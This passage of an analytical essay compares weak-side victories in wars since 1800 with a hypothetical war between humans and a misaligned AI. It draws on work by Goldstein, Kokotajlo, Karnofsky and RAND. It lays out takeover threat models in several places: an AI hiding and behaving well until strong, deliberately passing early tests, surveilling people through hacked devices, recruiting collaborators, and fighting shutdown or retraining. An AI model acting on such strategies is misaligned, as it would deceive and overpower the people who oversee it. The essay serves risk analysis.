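The size of the gap matters too. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers only AI systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks models of strategic conflict don't apply when one side is as dominant as a person stepping on an ant-hill. The wars since 1800 are limited in the same way, because even in the most unequal of them, both armies consisted of people who needed food and sleep. No war on the lists would resemble a conflict with an AI thousands of times stronger than its opponents.

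### A public that tires and a home to return to

In Mack's theory, the stronger side gives up when opposition at home becomes too great. An AI has no voters or conscripts' families to turn against the war. Losing a robot might set it back, but would not lead to public protests.

Mack's theory also covers dictatorships, whose elites can turn against a war, as Portugal's army officers did in 1974. Whether an AI could have a similar problem depends on whether it is one system or several. Goldstein allows for a single agent, a swarm of identical copies, or a union or government of different AIs. Identical copies would probably agree about the war. A coalition of different AIs might disagree over which member was losing the most hardware and what that member was getting in return.

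Such quarrels might not save the weaker side, however. Daniel Kokotajlo, who researches the future of AI, gave a historical parallel in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). The Aztec and Inca empires fell even though their Spanish conquerors also fought other Spaniards. Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico against orders and had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Francisco Pizarro fought other Spaniards in the middle of his conquest of Peru.

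An AI would probably also have more at stake than France had in Algeria. If people would shut it down or retrain it after a defeat, it would be fighting for its existence, or at least its goals. That would make it more like Rhodesia's white settlers than the French government.

The strong side's option of leaving explains much of the weak side's success in modern wars. On Arreguín-Toft's list, the strong side failed in 52 percent of wars since 1950. Without the eight independence wars against European empires, the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, that rate falls to 38 percent (13 failures in 34 wars). Six of those 13 failures were in wars between states, which tell us little about resistance to an occupier.

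An AI with machines all over the world would have nowhere to withdraw to. Goldstein argues that a war with an AI could also be hard to limit. Enemies sometimes limit a war by sparing each other's cities or respecting a border, which works because each side has something similar to protect. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so the two sides might not find a limit to agree on even if both wanted one. He proposes, among other things, granting AI systems some territory. This could give an AI somewhere to retreat to, but also a base from which to expand.

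A side that cannot withdraw can still lose. Governments fighting at home have also failed against most insurgencies since the First World War. Some fell because their own soldiers stopped fighting, as Assad's did in 2024. An AI's machines would not stop fighting because of low morale, but people might find ways to disable them or take them over.

### Whether time would favor the resistance

A long war hurts a modern state partly because its leaders have promised a quick victory. An AI that answers to nobody would not have this problem, but it would still suffer material losses, so the effect of a long war would depend on how fast it could replace them.

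Suppose an AI's factories add 8 percent to its stock of machines each month and the resistance destroys 5 percent. The stock grows 3 percent a month and doubles in two years. If the resistance can destroy 10 percent a month, the stock shrinks 2 percent a month and falls by almost 40 percent in two years. The FLN did not have to win the material contest in Algeria, but a resistance facing an AI might have to, and weak sides have seldom won such contests.

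Delay could also hurt the resistance because AI systems improve. Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, a standard theory in political science, to explain why this improvement makes a settlement harder. War destroys resources, so some division of what the two sides are fighting over should leave both better off than fighting. If the prize is worth 100, the AI has a 70 percent chance of winning it, and each side would lose 10 in a war, then the AI can expect 60 from fighting (70 minus 10) and the humans 20 (30 minus 10). Any deal that gives the AI between 60 and 80 is better for both.

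Suppose everyone expects the AI's chance of winning to reach 95 percent within a year. It could then expect 85 from a war, so it would have no reason to accept less, and the humans would get at most 15. That is worse than the 20 they can expect from fighting now. Unless the AI can make a binding promise not to use its future strength, the humans have a reason to attack early.

Goldstein adds that the two sides may disagree about their chances of winning, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war. He suggests measuring capabilities better and capping their growth, which would make a deal easier to reach and keep.

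In the colonial wars after 1945, rebels could expect their opponent's position to get worse. An AI's position would get worse only if something else were catching up with it, such as a rival AI or human defenses that improved faster than it did.

### What an AI could learn without informers

An AI might need less help from local people than modern states do, even states with excellent sensors. The online essay *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* argues that an AI able to hack phones and other devices would constantly know what its opponents were planning, and could concentrate on thinking several moves ahead.

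The capacity to monitor people could change as much as the sensors do. Even China's police can closely watch only a small part of the population. If Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies did nothing but watch people, there would be one for every 27 people on Earth, and they could follow ordinary conversations as well as those of suspects.

An AI that listened through devices would learn only what people said near a working one. War damages power and phone networks, and people who know someone is listening can meet in person, though this makes it harder to organize across a country. Like every occupier, the AI would also have trouble telling sincere cooperation from pretense. Some people would inform for it out of fear or for pay. It would probably depend on informers less than any government has, but nobody has tested how much less.

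### Obedience or resources

Strong states do better when they want something they can seize than when they need people to obey. An AI's goals would determine which of these it wanted. If it needed metal, land and electricity for purposes that had nothing to do with people, it could try to take them by force.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay about military technology and forms of government, suggests that smart weapons may let states produce military power without popular support, and that robot soldiers may follow orders human soldiers would refuse. One commenter objected that winning an occupation depends on legitimacy, and that robots are no better than riflemen at persuading people to cooperate. Another replied that a government with robots does not need to persuade anyone, as long as the robots can guard the mines that supply materials for more robots. The first commenter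 answered that no number of robots could hold a mine against a truly hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or displace everyone there.

A third commenter noticed that the two largely agreed, and that the main question was whether the owner would be willing to do that. The removals from Florida and the Caucasus support this reading. The claim that no number of robots would be enough is much less certain, because past occupiers were always short of soldiers, and an AI with its own factories might not be short of robots.

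A more limited aim also came up in the same debate. A state may want only to destroy its enemy's ability to threaten it, without governing anyone. An AI might likewise leave people alone if they could not attack it or build a rival system. This would require less obedience than colonial rule did. But small groups with computers can be dangerous to an AI, so it would have to keep watching everyone or control the supply of computing hardware.

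Guerrillas also depend on an enemy that holds back. An AI's casualties would mostly be machines, and its brutality would cause no scandal at home. It might still hold back if it needed people's labor, or if its training had left it with some concern for people, which is possible even if its goals are misaligned. Otherwise, guerrillas could not count on its restraint.

### Who would arm the resistance

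If an AI controlled only one country or region, other governments could arm its opponents, as the United States armed the mujahideen. There would be no outside government to help if the AI were fighting all of humanity.

Other AI systems might then be the only possible patrons. Karnofsky argues that spreading AI across many companies and governments would not protect humans if the AIs shared an interest in defeating them and coordinated, because the balance would then be between all the AIs and all the humans. He is answering a common objection to takeover scenarios, that no single system could overpower everyone else when so many others have AI.

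Coordination among AIs might fail, however. An AI that expected only a small share of the gains could do better by warning people about the others and asking for something in return. This depends partly on whether people could make promises that the AI had reason to believe. An alliance with a more capable partner can also end badly. Tlaxcalan warriors helped Cortés destroy the Aztec capital, but the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies.

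### An AI that still needs people

The conditions look different for an AI that relies on human workers, operators and suppliers and for one that does not:

| Condition that has hurt strong sides | AI that depends on people | AI that does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A public or elite that tires | Its human helpers may tire | Only if several AIs disagree |
| Somewhere to withdraw to | Probably absent | Probably absent |
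| Costs that rise with delay | Yes, through strikes and shortages | Only if it loses machines faster than it builds them |
| Reliance on local informants | Some | Little |
| Aims that need compliance | Yes | Only if its goals involve people |
| Restraint toward civilians | Some, because it needs their work | Only if its goals include it |
| Rivals that arm the resistance | Yes, unless it controls every major power | The same |

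History is a better guide to an AI that depends on human workers, as every government has. Such an AI would need people to mine copper, drive trucks, repair power lines and make chips. They could resist by working slowly, damaging equipment or staying at home, without having to fight the AI's machines. Shooting them would not get the work done.

In Erica Chenoweth's count, more than half of the nonviolent campaigns since 1900 succeeded, about twice the rate for violent ones. Since 2010, however, only about a third of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded. Nonviolent campaigns often win when soldiers, officials or business owners change sides. An AI's human helpers could also change sides, but its machines could not, so nonviolent resistance would become less effective as machines took over more of the work.

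*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) describes what this change could mean for seizing power. Even dictators today need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and either group can refuse. Advanced AI could do these jobs instead. The main risks the report identifies are AI systems loyal only to a country's or company's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Such coups could occur even in established democracies, according to the report.

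The plotters in that report are human, but the argument also applies to a misaligned AI. A person who wanted to rule through AI would have to remove the need for other people's cooperation, and a misaligned AI could then inherit a state that no longer needed their cooperation. The historical pattern would weaken gradually as that need declined, perhaps well before any AI tried to take over.

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* applies a similar argument to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. It argues that as other developers reach this level, disrupting an opponent's digital infrastructure at a critical moment will take fewer people. But disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it, and a small group that managed to disrupt one would still need people to obey it afterwards.

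How long AI would remain dependent on human cooperation is disputed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, its ability to change the world around it. An AI could be very capable and still have little power if people limited what it controlled. They expect organizations to hand over important decisions slowly, after a system has proved reliable in less important ones. If they are right, people would have years to notice a problem and withdraw their cooperation.

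There are two main reasons to doubt this. Some organizations are much less careful than others, and their competitors may feel they have to keep up. A misaligned AI might also pass the early tests deliberately. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that mostly behave well while people give them more to do, because an early revolt would fail. Good performance in minor jobs would be weak evidence that such a system could be trusted, though those jobs would still reveal systems that were merely unreliable.

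Refusing to cooperate with a misaligned AI would also be difficult, because workers might not know they were serving one. Their orders might come through an ordinary company with human managers. Some workers might know and not object. An AI could find willing collaborators by offering one side of a political dispute an advantage, as Germany did in occupied France.

### An AI that can do without people

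An AI would be independent of people if its machines could mine, manufacture, repair and defend everything it needed. No system is close to this. Chip production alone relies on thousands of specialized suppliers, most of which employ people with skills that robots lack. But no state since 1800 has been able to do without people, and several proposed causes of weak-side victory would disappear once an AI could.

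Human resistance would then have fewer ways to succeed. It could destroy machines faster than the AI replaced them, turn them against the AI, or get help from another AI. These are mostly contests of capability. Some weaker sides have won such contests, including Japan in 1905 and Israel in 1967, but with modern armies at least as skilled as their opponents'. People would be less likely to have such an army against an AI that already controlled most of the world's industry.

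People would still be hard to wipe out. A small RAND team led by Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, looked for ways AI could cause human extinction, starting from the hypothesis that it could not conclusively describe any. The team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change. It asked whether an attempt could succeed, but not whether an AI would make one.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer reports that even a war with every nuclear weapon in the world would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team did conclude that extinction through disease or extreme warming was possible, but immensely difficult. An AI would need all of the following:

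- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that could do it
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people as society collapsed

An AI that depended on people could not finish killing them all, because it would destroy its own support before the last survivors were dead. Its need for human helpers would also give people a chance to stop it before it became independent.

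But Vermeer's finding is about survival, and a weak side can survive without winning. Kissinger's remark that guerrillas win if they do not lose depends on their enemy eventually getting tired and leaving. If an AI wanted the world's industry but not its remote mountains and islands, a few hundred thousand people might live in those places for generations without ever threatening the AI.

### An AI that begins as the weaker side

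Any misaligned AI would probably start out much weaker than the governments it opposed, so it would have the same reasons as insurgents to avoid open confrontation. The record of weaker sides would then apply to the AI instead of its human opponents. Karnofsky compares such AIs to a population that avoids isolated, doomed attacks on its government until it sees a real chance of winning. He expects scattered incidents before then, but not enough to make the world stop using AI. Goldstein mentions guerrilla war as a possible form of conflict and thinks states with weak political institutions would be most vulnerable.

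Governments would face a new version of the identification problem. Harmful AI agents might run on the same computers as useful ones, and shutting everything down would hurt the public much as bombing a village does. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes an exercise in which four groups of current and former officials, RAND analysts and other researchers faced this problem while playing the president's senior security advisers. They first had to respond to a cyberattack of unknown origin that had struck vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and had begun to take over factories.

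The players had several of the problems that strong sides have had in guerrilla wars:

- **They could not tell who the enemy was.** If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict with it. If a rogue AI was, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could not do both.
- **They lacked local information.** The government could see little of what the agents were doing, and would have had to rely on the owners and operators of the affected networks.
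- **They could not strike selectively.** They did not know which systems to shut down, doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown, and worried about the effects on society.

Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to AI agents that had already spread so far. Smith and colleagues took this as a reason to prepare backups, response plans and better analysis before any crisis. The exercise is poor evidence about how likely such a crisis is, because the scenario began with the agents already widespread. It also recorded what people said in two-hour sessions and did not simulate a contest that either side could win. But it suggests that governments would start with the same lack of information that Lyall and Wilson blame for failed counterinsurgencies.

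### The conquistadors as a precedent

In an AI Impacts essay, Kokotajlo uses conquests from before 1800 to argue that a small force does not need overwhelming technology to conquer a much larger one. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers when he captured Indian Ocean ports for Portugal, and his rivals sometimes had more cannons.

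Kokotajlo credits the conquerors' success to moderately better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and left. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings new allies for the next battle. He therefore suggests that an AI takeover might look like a war between two groups of humans, one of them advised by AIs that end up in charge.

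The most common objection is that disease explains much of the Spanish success. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and helped start a civil war before Pizarro arrived, and it spread through Mexico while Cortés was fighting there. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three histories. He points out that plague played no part in Afonso's victories. This is a fair reply, although Afonso had more limited aims and did not achieve all of them. His attack on Aden failed in 1513, and Portugal never closed the Red Sea to its rivals.

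Kokotajlo also chose cases that were spectacular successes. When someone asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved. He admits that his cases prove nothing about AI. They are best read as refuting the claim that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined.

They also differ from most weak-side victories since 1800. The Viet Cong and the Taliban had to outlast an enemy who could leave, while Cortés had to conquer people in their own homeland. He did it by gathering enough local allies that his side was no longer weak. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Such a war would not have qualified for Arreguín-Toft's list under his rules.

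An AI that hid until it had enough allies, money and machines would resemble Cortés more than the Taliban, so the rise in weak-side victories since 1800 is a poor guide to its chances. Much of that rise came from colonial wars, from which the stronger side could withdraw. Governments fighting a misaligned AI would be defending their own countries and could lose everything. Once people understood the danger, the AI could not count on them to give up as France did.

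Before then, it might benefit from the low stakes that Mack described. If most voters saw a misaligned AI as a security problem at a few companies, a government might hesitate to shut down systems that hospitals, banks and millions of jobs depended on. The AI could also grow much faster than any guerrilla movement, because copying software takes far less time than raising and training a soldier.
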